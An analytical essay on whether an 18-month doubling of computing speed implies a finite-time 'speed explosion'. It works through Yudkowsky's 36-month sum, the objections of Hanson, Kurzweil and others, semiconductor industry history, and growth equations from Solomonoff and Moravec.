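# Does an 18-month doubling of computing speed imply an intelligence explosion? Constant-speed researchers and computers as research assistants

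## The argument and where it came from

Computers have become faster at a fairly steady rate for decades, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked what would happen to that rate if computers did the research themselves. One answer is a speed explosion, in which computing speed grows ever faster because the researchers who improve computers run as software on each new generation of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) gives a very bare statement of the idea in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

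Yudkowsky starts from this premise: "Given human researchers of constant speed, computing speeds double every 18 months." He then supposes that the researchers themselves run on the computers. The first doubling still takes 18 months. After that the researchers think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of subjective time take only 9 calendar months. The following doubling takes 4.5 months. The total time approaches 36 months, when computing speed in the model becomes infinite.

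An 18-month doubling of computing speed does not by itself imply an explosion. If researchers work at a constant speed and the doubling time stays fixed, computing speed grows exponentially. Starting from 1, speed after *t* months is *s* = 2^(*t*/18), which is 4 after 36 months, about 100 after ten years and about 10,000 after twenty. Speed is finite at every date, and every doubling takes 18 months. The explosion comes entirely from dropping the assumption that researchers work at a constant speed.

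Critics of the premise argue that the researchers behind the 18-month figure already had the fastest computers of their day as assistants. If so, the figure already includes some of the benefit of faster computers, and Yudkowsky's calculation counts that benefit twice.

### What doubles every 18 months

Computing speed here means the number of operations per second that a computer of a given cost can perform. People often call its growth "Moore's law", after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, but they also use the term for the growth of several other quantities, which have not all grown at the same rate.

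Moore's own observation was about how many transistors, the switches used to build chips, fit into a given area. More transistors do not automatically make a computer faster, because designers also need an architecture that puts them to use, as one commenter pointed out under an earlier post of Yudkowsky's. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, limits how quickly the processor can get through steps that must be done in sequence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used price-performance, meaning calculations per second per unit of cost, in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

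Price-performance and computing speed as defined here are nearly the same thing, since fixing the budget converts the first into the second. But both can hide the difference between faster chips and more chips, which matters for researchers made of software. If a chip halves in price and gets no faster, the same money buys two chips and twice the operations per second, but a program that must run its steps in order on one chip gains nothing. Yudkowsky recognized this problem but assumed it would not apply to simulated brains. He reasoned that human brains do many things in parallel, so a simulated brain could speed up by spreading over the extra chips.

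Yudkowsky needed some such assumption because, as he notes, serial processor speeds (the speed of work done one step after another) left their historical trend in 2004. Transistor density was still on trend when he wrote in 2013. His premise that "computing speeds double every 18 months" was therefore already false for serial speed, though it could still hold for total operations per second.

The 18-month figure is also less certain than it looks. It is usually credited to David House, an Intel executive who was talking about chip performance, whereas Moore forecast in 1975 that the number of components per chip would double every two years. In the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave 18 months as the doubling time of processor speed in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* and added that it used to be two years. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) wrote in *Is a singularity just around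 the corner?* that computing power had doubled roughly every two years over the previous half-century.

Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005) gives the doubling time for transistors as "eighteen months to two years", and the counts in the same passage fit two years better. They rise from less than a thousand transistors on a typical chip to hundreds of millions over forty years. Doubling every two years multiplies the count by about a million in that time, which turns a few hundred transistors into a few hundred million. Doubling every 18 months multiplies it by about 100 million, which would have produced chips with tens of billions. Yudkowsky reports doubling times from twelve months to three years across all the measures that people track.

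The choice of first doubling time hardly affects the shape of the argument. The time to infinity is always twice that doubling time, so it is 36 months if the first doubling takes 18 months, 48 months if it takes two years, and 72 months if it takes three.

### Speed, intelligence and economic growth

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In 1965 Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". Good's passage describes growth in the designer's ability, but gives no doubling time or other timescale for it.

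In a speed explosion, the designers think faster but get no cleverer. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) says that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are each logically possible without the other. He also shows how they might combine. Suppose each machine takes two years, as it experiences them, to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If this could go on forever, there would be infinitely many generations within four years of outside time, and both speed and intelligence would exceed any limit. Chalmers adds that this is physically impossible, though he sees no reason to think human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

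A general economic speed-up is different from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's example is another of Hanson's models, in which software copies of human brains do skilled work and can be made as freely as computers. Hanson concluded that the world economy would double in a matter of months. But nobody in the model is smarter than an existing human, and the model doesn't include minds that invent smarter minds.

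Even if every step in the 36-month sum held, it would establish only a speed explosion. Good's intelligence explosion requires a further premise, that researchers who think very fast would go on to find better designs for minds. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), the post in which he worked out the mathematics, Yudkowsky himself remarks that considering merely faster researchers is not a very interesting way to look at the subject, because the hard part is working out what smarter ones would do.

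A finite-time singularity is a date at which some quantity in a model goes to infinity. Exponential growth never produces one, and faster growth doesn't always. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Such growth eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but is still finite on every date. The paper's author doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. If a model has a singularity, something left out of its equations must change the growth before that date.

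### From Good to the 36-month sum

Twenty years after Good, the machine learning theorist Ray Solomonoff quantified a similar feedback loop. In Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the cost of computing halves every four years, and the rate of improvement is proportional to the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together. Once the artificial scientists match the human ones in capacity, the halving time drops from four years to two. As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more artificial scientists, who lower the cost further.

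The time it takes for the research community in Solomonoff's equations to become infinitely large depends on the budget. With yearly spending that would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, he put this "infinity point" about 11 years away. With ten times that budget it was less than five years away, and with a tenth of it, more than twenty-one. He didn't take these dates literally, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He predicted only that the scientific community would become at least 100 times as large within the 11 years. Chalmers credits him with the argument for a speed explosion, but Solomonoff's equations describe growth in the size of the research community and don't require anyone to think faster.

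Yudkowsky's version, in which the researchers do think faster, dates from a mailing-list argument in November 1996. Hanson had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied that smartness was not needed. He started from computer power doubling every two years and argued that if those are two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them, computer power goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence. Hanson (1996) replied the next day under the same heading that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the step from years to subjective years needed an argument.

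Yudkowsky's essay *Staring at the Singularity*, written the same year, goes through the same halving steps and predicts a singularity by 2021. Chalmers reports that the essay is now labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its date or its argument from hardware trends. Yudkowsky now writes on his website that the kind of singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) modeled the question in a few lines of algebra in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He supposed that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If a constant number of humans add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in the ordinary Moore's law. If computers add all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, there is a singularity. The singularity still occurs in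 the mixed case, which Moravec thought the most realistic, where humans keep contributing at a steady pace and computers gradually overtake them.

Moravec stated openly that he was simplifying "the old days" by assuming that the humans in the first case worked "unassisted", which is the assumption the critics reject. He also thought it surely too optimistic to assume that every addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker versions of this assumption and found that the singularity was surprisingly hard to get rid of.

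*Sustained Strong Recursion* came out of a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in late 2008. Yudkowsky wrote it partly to answer Tim Tyler, a commenter who held that Moore's law was already a process of self-improvement. He distinguishes engineers who use computers from engineers who are programs running on computers. For the second case, he imagines that the whole economy runs on its own chips, including the customers, the investors and suitably fast robots, and that progress depends on the researchers' experienced time in the same way it used to depend on calendar time. He calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic".

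When Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2013, he was responding to Kurzweil in particular. Some years before, he had asked Kurzweil about a chart on which the price of computing power kept falling along its historical trend, even past the point where a $1,000 computer would match a billion human brains. He asked whether it made sense to extend a trend set by human engineers into a world with minds that powerful. Kurzweil answered that the machine intelligence would be what kept the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect. Chips improve because engineers improve them, so faster engineers should speed up the trend.

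Yudkowsky offers the 36-month sum as the "fully-as-naive extrapolation in the other direction". Kurzweil assumed a fixed rate of progress per calendar year, no matter who did the research, while Yudkowsky assumes a fixed rate per year of the researchers' own experience. He adds that one might not believe the result as a quantitative estimate, or believe that real growth would even roughly follow such a curve before reaching physical limits. He keeps the weaker claim that research ought to go substantially faster if researchers could use its results to think faster. Hanson's 1996 demand still applies to that claim. Someone has to show that the rate of doubling depends on the time researchers experience rather than on calendar time.

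## Does progress follow the calendar or the researchers' time?

The history of computing cannot show whether speed doubles every 18 months of calendar time, no matter who does the research, or every 18 months of research time, meaning time as the researchers experience it. The two are equal for human researchers, so every past measurement of computing speed fits both possibilities.

Yudkowsky admits in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that we can't tell from direct measurements whether Moore's law is exponential in the number of times Mars has gone round the Sun or in the researchers' subjective time. He prefers the second because we already know that chips improve through engineers' work, not through the motion of planets.

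The two rules give different results only when researchers think faster or slower than humans. Suppose they think ten times as fast and stay at that speed. In 18 calendar months they do 180 months of research. The calendar rule gives one doubling in that time, while the research-time rule gives ten, which makes computers about 1,000 times faster.

Yudkowsky's research-time rule counts the time researchers spend experimenting and building as well as thinking, and it assumes that their hands and senses speed up in proportion to their minds. The historical record provides no evidence about this assumption either, because all past engineers had human hands as well as human brains.

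### Minds a million times faster

Yudkowsky argues for the research-time rule with an extreme case. Neurons fire between about 2 and 200 times per second, and their signals travel at no more than about 100 meters per second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. By his estimate, each neural operation also gives off about a million times more heat than the physical minimum. He concludes that thinking could run a million times faster without exotic computers. A mind at that speed would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and the period from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would pass in about 21 hours. He questions whether such minds would still need 18 calendar months to produce the next generation of hardware.

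Under the calendar rule, researchers who think a million times faster would experience 1.5 million years between doublings, which is very hard to believe. Under the research-time rule, a doubling would take 47 seconds, which is also hard to believe. Yudkowsky applies the million-fold figure only to "internal" thinking that doesn't have to wait for the outside world, and chip factories are in the outside world. If thinking took half of the 18 months and nothing could shorten the other half, researchers of any speed would still need at least nine months. The example is strong evidence against a strict calendar rule, but it doesn't show that research speeds up in proportion to thought.

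### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil told Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would keep the trend going. He also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as machines' ability to solve problems. The two effects would cancel, and the doubling time would stay the same.

Yudkowsky points out that Kurzweil was answering on the spot in 2001 and may have changed his position since. He also offers a better defense than Kurzweil did. Moore's law has lasted through many generations and several types of hardware, whereas nobody has experience with superintelligent machines, so one could argue that a forecast should rely on Moore's law.

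Suppose the researchers move to faster computers after each doubling. The two effects then cancel only if each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. To keep the doubling time at 18 calendar months, the first doubling must take 18 months of research, the second 36, the third 72 and the fourth 144. After ten doublings, the next would need more than 1,500 years of research. Yet on Yudkowsky's premise, every doubling in the human era took the same 18 months of research. The work would have to start getting harder exactly when machines took it over, and at exactly the rate that cancels their speed. Yudkowsky calls this a "specific unsupported miraculous irregularity". He accepts that chips might later become much harder to improve, but all the improvements available before then would still come quickly.

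Yudkowsky claims in this reply that any regular rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would also imply, falsely, that human engineers could not have kept up exponential progress. That would be true if the amount of research done each month had stayed constant, but he notes that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive generations of processors. Chips could have been getting harder to improve all along, while ever larger teams kept progress exponential. In that case Kurzweil's suggestion needs no sudden change in difficulty when machines take over, though the size of the increase would still have to be right.

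### The outside view and the Lucas critique

Yudkowsky describes the disagreement as a conflict between two general methods of forecasting. The first is the outside view, a term from psychology for predicting a case from the record of similar cases while ignoring its special details. People predict when they'll finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by picturing this year's shopping. The more detail they picture, the more optimistic and less accurate their estimates become. Similarly, people planning a project are often less accurate about it than outsiders with experience of similar projects.

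Applied to computers, the outside view favors measured curves, such as the number of transistors on a chip, over models based on the "difficulty" of the next chip or the "knowledge" engineers have built up. Nobody has measured those two quantities, and another pair of hidden quantities might give an entirely different forecast. Hanson, whom Yudkowsky names as the main proponent of the outside view in this debate, argued that new abstractions are far too easy to invent and should prove useful on familiar cases, where we can check them, before anyone relies on them for unfamiliar ones.

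Hanson also made a historical argument in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Tools often help to improve other tools, and sometimes a set of tools improves together very quickly. Hanson argued that these bursts usually end soon, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that tried to do it. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of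 builders and users.

In the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips". Better tools made Engelbart's team only slightly faster at building the next tools, whereas a researcher who is a program speeds up with every new computer. The difference is real, but it also fits Hanson's earlier warning that people always find reasons why the current case is an exception.

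The Lucas critique supports the other side. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas discussed the Phillips curve, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment that economists had observed while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped doing so in order to lower unemployment, employers and employees came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas argued that, in general, a relationship observed under one policy may not hold under another. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists need to model the causes of the relationship.

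Moore's law has also been observed only while everyone contributing to it had a brain that ran at human speed. Researchers who run on computers would change that condition. Yudkowsky argues that nearly any reasonable causal model in which engineers' thinking helps produce better chips should predict faster progress once the engineers think faster. The calendar rule has no such model behind it, unless it includes a reason why the problems would get harder as fast as the researchers speed up.

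The outside view doesn't clearly support the calendar rule, because people who use it disagree about which past cases to extend. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, first rules out faster-than-exponential growth, then takes Moore's law as the best historical analogy for the growth of machine intelligence, using a rate of 60% a year, or a doubling about every 18 months. Hanson instead extends the series of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth. He predicts that the next transition will bring a doubling time of a week to a month. An online commenter chose "beliefs in coming of a new world" as the relevant class and gave it a 0% success rate. Yudkowsky thinks the outside view works well for Christmas shopping because one year's shopping is so much like the last. When everyone comes up with a different "obvious" comparison,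 he thinks they are extrapolating too far.

I think Yudkowsky is right about this, but the Lucas critique also applies to his own curve. The claim that computing speed doubles every 18 months of research time is another pattern from the human era, with the time axis relabeled. Customers, factories and investment may all have helped to set the 18-month figure, so it might not hold if only the researchers' speed changed. Commenting on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson complained that the model was "extremely stark" and left out the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models. Yudkowsky readily conceded that his side of the debate made only vague qualitative predictions. His causal argument gives a good reason to expect faster researchers to make faster progress, but very little support for the specific 36-month sum.

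### Moore's law as an industry plan

Under both rules, the 18 months measures how fast researchers could go, but it might instead reflect how fast companies chose to go. In a footnote, Yudkowsky raises the possibility that Intel adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations, spending more when the next step was hard and less when it was easy. That would produce a smooth trend even if some steps were much harder than others. He thought this could be tested in principle, since someone at Intel would have had to make those decisions, but he didn't know how to check it from easily available data.

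Chip companies had good reasons to keep to a common schedule. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* describes Moore's law as a shared target for an industry in which many organizations need each other's innovations but can't fully see each other's work. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel, describes it as a tool that Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep to the schedule only if other firms developed the materials and equipment in time, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up formal roadmaps to fix the direction and pace of innovation.

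Such accounts often call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Mollick (2006) explains that predictions made with the law are supposed to become production goals, and meeting those goals then seems to confirm the law. But he finds the praise for the law unwarranted given its actual performance. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore originally projected a doubling every year, then changed the rate to every two years after adding more recent data. Since he revised the target to fit the data, the target can't be the only thing setting the pace.

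If firms spent just enough to meet a fixed schedule, faster researchers might not make computers improve any faster. A company whose engineers worked twice as fast could keep the same schedule with about half as many of them. The trend would then follow the calendar, as Kurzweil assumed, but for commercial reasons unrelated to rising difficulty. This is the best argument for the calendar rule that I know of, but it holds only if firms keep to the schedule even when they could beat it.

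Chip manufacturing technology began to advance on a faster schedule in the 1990s. New generations had been arriving about every three years. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, reports that after 1992 SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chip companies and the US government had set up to improve manufacturing, set out to reduce this to two. The industry's 1994 roadmap still assumed three-year intervals, but the next generation, with 250-nanometer features, came a year early, and the 1997 roadmap adopted the two-year pace.

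Bill Spencer, who ran SEMATECH during this period, told a workshop that the time needed to double the number of transistors in a given area had fallen from 18 months to 12 (National Research Council, *Semiconductors*, 2002). These times are shorter than shrinking features alone would explain. Going from 350 to 250 nanometers only about doubles the number of transistors that fit, so moving from three-year to two-year generations shortens the doubling time from 36 months to 24. By either set of figures, the pace rose by half. Spencer also asked why the industry had chosen two years, and had no obvious answer except that a group of companies had discussed it and decided that it was possible and therefore desirable.

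The fall in prices sped up even more. By Flamm's figures, the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by about 62% a year from 1995 to 1999, so the time it took to halve shrank from about 16 months to about 9. These halving times closely resemble the first two steps of Yudkowsky's series, except that no engineer was thinking any faster. But prices are an imperfect measure of technical progress, because they also depend on competition and profit margins. Spencer noted that memory chip prices stayed flat for several years in the early 1990s, while producers made large profits, and then dropped sharply when the industry had too much capacity.

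These figures are a problem for both rules, because chips improved faster in the 1990s although people thought no faster. The time per doubling, whether measured in calendar time or research time, can stay fixed only while effort, competition and coordination between firms stay about the same. The size of the roadmap's contribution is uncertain. Spencer ran the consortium, and Flamm was one of the officials who helped devise the policy of opening it to foreign companies, so both had some stake in its success. Flamm also says that growing worldwide competition would have pushed firms to move faster anyway.

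The roadmaps also give little sign that the plan held anyone back. The 1994 edition extended the existing trend to features of 70 nanometers in 2010, according to Semiconductor Digest. By December 2008, a commenter under Yudkowsky's post described the industry as already moving from 45 nanometers to 32. Some people in the industry repeatedly called for a slower pace because new generations were so expensive to develop, but nobody acted on it. According to Flamm, this is because no firm can easily slow down while its rivals are likely to keep going and reach the market first. The same pressure would apply to a firm with faster researchers. It could save money by keeping to the old schedule, but it would risk losing customers to a competitor that used the extra speed.

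A plan also doesn't easily explain why the growth was exponential. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* points out that solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing have improved exponentially too, and suggests that this kind of progress is somehow built into the technology, while its pace may depend on the society that develops it. If so, the effect of faster researchers on the pace depends partly on whether other people are faster too. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the customers and investors run on the same chips as the engineers, so a two-year plan would presumably mean two years of their own time. If only the engineers were fast, their customers would still replace computers at human speed, and their investors would still need years to earn back the cost of a factory.

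## What happens when researchers run on the computers they improve

Suppose the research-time rule is right, so every doubling of computing speed takes 18 months of the researchers' own time. Suppose also that the researchers run as software on the machines they improve, starting at human speed. On a computer of speed *s*, they do *s* months of research each calendar month.

### The sum in steps

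In the 36-month sum, the researchers keep their old computers until they finish a full doubling, and then they all move to the new ones at once. The total can't exceed 36 months because each doubling takes half of the time that remains. The first doubling takes 18 of the 36 months, and the second takes 9 of the remaining 18. After ten doublings, computers are about 1,000 times faster and about one day remains.

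The researchers would see computing speed double every 18 months, just as human engineers did, so they would not notice an explosion. The first ten doublings would take 15 years of their lives. They would never experience infinite speed, because reaching it would take infinitely many 18-month periods. Yudkowsky points out in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that the main difference they would notice is that the planets would seem to slow down in the sky.

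### The same feedback without steps

Yudkowsky also gives a continuous version, in which the researchers always run on the fastest computers that their research so far makes possible. Let *y* be research time in months, counted from the moment the researchers move onto computers. The research curve *R*, which gives computing speed as a function of research time, is then

*s* = *R*(*y*) = 2^(*y*/18)

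Research time passes *s* times as fast as calendar time, so its rate per calendar month is

d*y*/d*t* = 2^(*y*/18)

To solve this equation, consider how much calendar time each month of research takes. At speed *s* it takes 1/*s* of a month, which is 2^(−*y*/18). Adding up these amounts from the start gives

*t* = (18/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*y*/18)) = (18/ln 2) × (1 − 1/*s*)

The natural logarithm of 2, written ln 2, is about 0.693, so 18/ln 2 is about 26 months. Speed reaches 2 after 13 months, 4 after 19.5 months and 8 after about 22.7 months, and it goes to infinity at 26 months.

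The continuous version is ten months shorter because the researchers use each improvement as soon as they make it. In the stepwise sum, they do the first 18 months of research entirely at speed 1. In the continuous version, their speed rises from 1 to 2 during the same research, so it takes 13 calendar months. Every later doubling also takes about 0.72 times as long as in the stepwise sum, which reduces the total from 36 months to 26. If the researchers get new machines twice per doubling, the total is about 31 months, and if they get them after every month of research, it is about 26.5.

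Yudkowsky's 2013 report leaves out the constants and writes the equation as d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, where e is about 2.718. This amounts to measuring time in units of 26 months. The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), where *C* is the time at which *y* becomes infinite. If *y* and *t* both start at zero, *C* is one unit, or 26 months, rather than the 36 months he gives in the sentence just before the equation. He doesn't comment on the difference, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

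In terms of speed, the equation becomes d*s*/d*t* = *s*²/26. One factor of *s* comes from ordinary exponential progress, in which each month of research adds a fixed percentage to computing speed. The other comes from the researchers, who fit *s* months of research into each calendar month. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples its rate of increase. With human researchers, only the first factor remains, giving d*s*/d*t* = *s*/26, which means speed doubles every 18 months.

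### Which research curves lead to infinity

Computing speed doesn't have to be an exponential function of research time. Yudkowsky suggests using whatever curve one expects human engineers to follow as *R* in d*y*/d*t* = *R*(*y*). A month of research then takes 1/*R*(*y*) calendar months. The model has a singularity if and only if an infinite amount of research takes a finite amount of calendar time, meaning that the integral of 1/*R*(*y*) is finite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the same test to equations for AI capability and calls it the "blow-up condition".

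The table below compares five research curves. On each, speed doubles in the first 18 months of research. The first four have the form (1 + *y*/*b*)^*p*, where *p* is the power and *b* is a constant chosen so that the first doubling takes those 18 months.

| Research curve | Speed after 20 years with human researchers | Result when the researchers run on the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Square root (power 0.5) | 6 | No infinity; speed rises by the same amount each year and reaches 21 after 20 years |
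| Linear (power 1) | 14 | No infinity; speed doubles every 12.5 months |
| Power 1.1 | 16 | Infinity after about 17 years |
| Quadratic (power 2) | 43 | Infinity after about 43 months |
| Exponential | 10,000 | Infinity after about 26 months |

Exponential progress matters less than one might expect. On the quadratic curve, human researchers would make computers only 43 times faster in twenty years, instead of 10,000 times. Yet if the researchers ran on the computers they improve, speed would become infinite only 17 months later than on the exponential curve. Near the linear curve, however, the outcome is very sensitive to the exact power. Measurements over twenty years of human research could easily fail to distinguish power 1 from power 1.1, but only power 1.1 leads to infinite speed.

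In this model, feedback can't slow progress, because researchers who start at human speed and only get faster will always have done at least as much research as humans would have by the same date. Even on the square root curve, they reach speed 21 in the time it takes humans to reach 6. Yudkowsky disagrees in the comments under his 2008 post, where he says that with sublinear returns, the version with feedback would be slower than the original.

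In his 1999 note, Moravec tried different functions relating computing power to world knowledge to see which ones produced a singularity. The singularity remained when he replaced the exponential of knowledge with the exponential of its square root, and then of its fourth root. It disappeared when he made computing power proportional to knowledge, and returned when he made computing power proportional to the square of knowledge. A square could arise if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

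Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) solved d*x*/d*t* = *x*^(1+1/*n*) and found that *x* reaches infinity at *t* = *n*. A power of 1.01 is therefore enough to produce a singularity, although it takes 100 time units instead of the one needed with a power of 2. When he set d*x*/d*t* to *x*(1 + log *x*), which grows only slightly faster than linearly, he got doubly exponential growth, which has no singularity. Squaring the factor in brackets brought the singularity back.

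*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* credits Moravec with the condition that the *n*th generation of machines must be faster than the first by more than about *n* × log *n* × log log *n*, and so on. Neither of his notes mentions generations. In the 2003 note, he only builds up a product of this kind inside a differential equation and wonders what its limit might be. But the two conditions are equivalent if every generation takes the same amount of research time.

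The general condition can also account for the chip industry's growing effort on each generation. Suppose research effort doubled every 36 months while computing speed doubled every 18. Each time the total research ever done doubled, speed would have quadrupled, so the research curve would be quadratic. In general, the curve's power is the doubling time of effort divided by the doubling time of speed, and it is greater than 1 whenever speed grows faster than effort.

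Yudkowsky reports that computing power grew faster than Intel's investment in research and factories. If so, growing research teams would delay the singularity in the model but not remove it. This calculation counts two researchers working for one year the same as one working for two. Yudkowsky thinks extra people are worth less than extra time. If he is right, effective effort grew even more slowly, and the exponent would be even higher.

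### Adding researchers instead of speeding them up

The feedback can produce a singularity even if nobody thinks faster. In Solomonoff's model, *c* is the size of the research community, with the human community counted as 1, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Each year's spending, which can be called *m*, adds artificial researchers in proportion to how cheap computing is:

d*c*/d*t* = *mx*

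Meanwhile *x* grows at a percentage rate proportional to *c*. Solomonoff sets this rate so that a community of size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years, which makes the constant *A* equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Combining the two equations gives

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *m*

Once the community is large, the squared term is much bigger than the others. A community twice the size then grows four times as fast, as computing speed does in Yudkowsky's equation. In the exact solution, the community reaches infinite size at about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years for Solomonoff's three levels of spending, roughly a tenth of a year earlier than the dates he published.

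*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* attributes the stepwise sum to Solomonoff, with a first doubling of two years. That sum isn't in his article, but it matches the one Yudkowsky posted to the mailing list in 1996.

Moravec's mixed case, in which humans keep working while computers gradually overtake them, shows how late the feedback can become visible. Assume again that a doubling takes 18 months of human research, and suppose that software researchers at first contribute 1% as much as the humans do. After five years computers are 11 times faster, compared with 10 times if the humans had worked alone. After nine years they are about 170 times faster instead of 64 times, and their speed becomes infinite at the end of the tenth year. In those ten years humans working alone would have made computers about 100 times faster, just enough for the software researchers to match them. If the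 software researchers match the humans from the start, computing speed becomes infinite after exactly 18 months.

### Ten years without progress

Yudkowsky uses his equation to work out what would happen if research got stuck. He supposes that in a world of human engineers, chips would stop improving in 2020 and start again in 2030 after a difficult breakthrough. In his model, the research curve is then flat for ten years of research time, which the researchers work through at the speed they had reached when progress stopped.

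He was writing at the end of 2008, so 2020 was about 12 years, or eight doublings, away. Eight doublings would make the researchers 256 times as fast as humans. If they then went ten years of their own time without progress, about 14 days would pass in the outside world.

The same obstacle would delay the researchers for ten calendar years if they met it before their first improvement, but for only 15 months if they met it after three doublings. A research curve that stays flat forever stops the process. Yudkowsky says that growth of this kind can get stuck for a billion years if its output is flat or bounded. His example is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. It can speed itself up once, but the faster version can't speed itself up any further.

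Physical limits also flatten the curve eventually. In the continuous model, researchers would reach a limit of 1,000 times the starting speed about 19 hours before speed would become infinite, and a limit of one million times about a minute before. The height of the limit therefore has almost no effect on when growth ends, though it greatly affects how fast computers are by then.

### What the equation leaves out

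Research can proceed at speed *s* only if everything it depends on speeds up too, including factories, customers, robots and sensors. If the robots and sensors are the bottleneck, Yudkowsky replaces *R* with the curve for their improvement. If robots needed 36 months of research per doubling instead of 18, and all other work had to wait for them, speed would become infinite after about 52 months instead of 26.

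The model also assumes that physical limits are still distant and that simulated brains can use extra parallel hardware to run faster. The researchers move onto each new machine without delay, so the generation time, the calendar time each loop takes, shrinks toward zero. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know how a whole civilization would come to run on its computers.

The model leaves out some things that would make progress faster. Yudkowsky notes that cheaper computing would allow more researchers as well as faster ones, and that somebody might pay extra for researchers who ran at twice the usual speed. Above all, he expects people would try to make the simulated researchers more intelligent.

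Hanson complained that the model left out the usual parts of growth models, and he also objected to the word "recursion". He had understood it to mean a loop of factors that each help the next one grow, and he pointed out that such loops don't always produce accelerating growth. If the word instead means accelerating growth, someone has to show that faster researchers would produce it. The omitted parts he had in mind probably include labor, capital and technology, which economists commonly model as separate quantities. Yudkowsky's equation doesn't include wages, capital or decisions about how much to spend on research.

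In reply, Yudkowsky said that by "recursion" he meant changing an equation from *y* = *F*(*t*) to d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*). He gave the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. The friend's income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If the friend instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his wealth grows by about 4% a year indefinitely. Reinvestment turns steady growth into exponential growth, and the same change turns exponential growth in computing speed into a singularity.

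Yudkowsky tests whether a feedback is strong by imagining that the system is suddenly given an improvement. If the simulated researchers received chips from six doublings in the future, with no new knowledge, their research would go 64 times as fast by outside clocks. Yudkowsky meant the model only to illustrate this kind of feedback, and it does, but it can't show which real systems would behave this way, which was Hanson's question.

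Five years later Yudkowsky objected in turn that Hanson's model of an economy of copied human minds ignored faster, larger and better-designed brains. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean considering it negligible, and that a model usually can't include every important factor. Yudkowsky accepted this but said that Hanson's omissions biased the result in a predictable direction. Yudkowsky's own equation does somewhat better by that standard, because its omissions don't all bias the result in the same direction. Slow factories and increasingly difficult research would delay the growth, while additional or cleverer researchers would speed it up.

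One more omission affects the research curve itself: the computers on the human engineers' desks were getting faster all the time.

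## The objection that researchers already use fast computers

Yudkowsky's premise holds the researchers' speed constant but leaves out the speed of their tools. One reader of his 2013 report proposed amending it to "Human researchers, using top-of-the-line computers as assistants." The reader had the impression that computers mattered more for designing chips than for designing the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, though they were useful for both.

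Tim Tyler had raised a similar objection in 2008. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky attributed to him the line "But chip engineers use computers now, so Moore's Law is already recursive!" and admitted he was using Tyler as a strawman. Tyler replied that he had never said those words, but was happy to defend something close to them. He held that each generation of technology speeds up progress toward the next.

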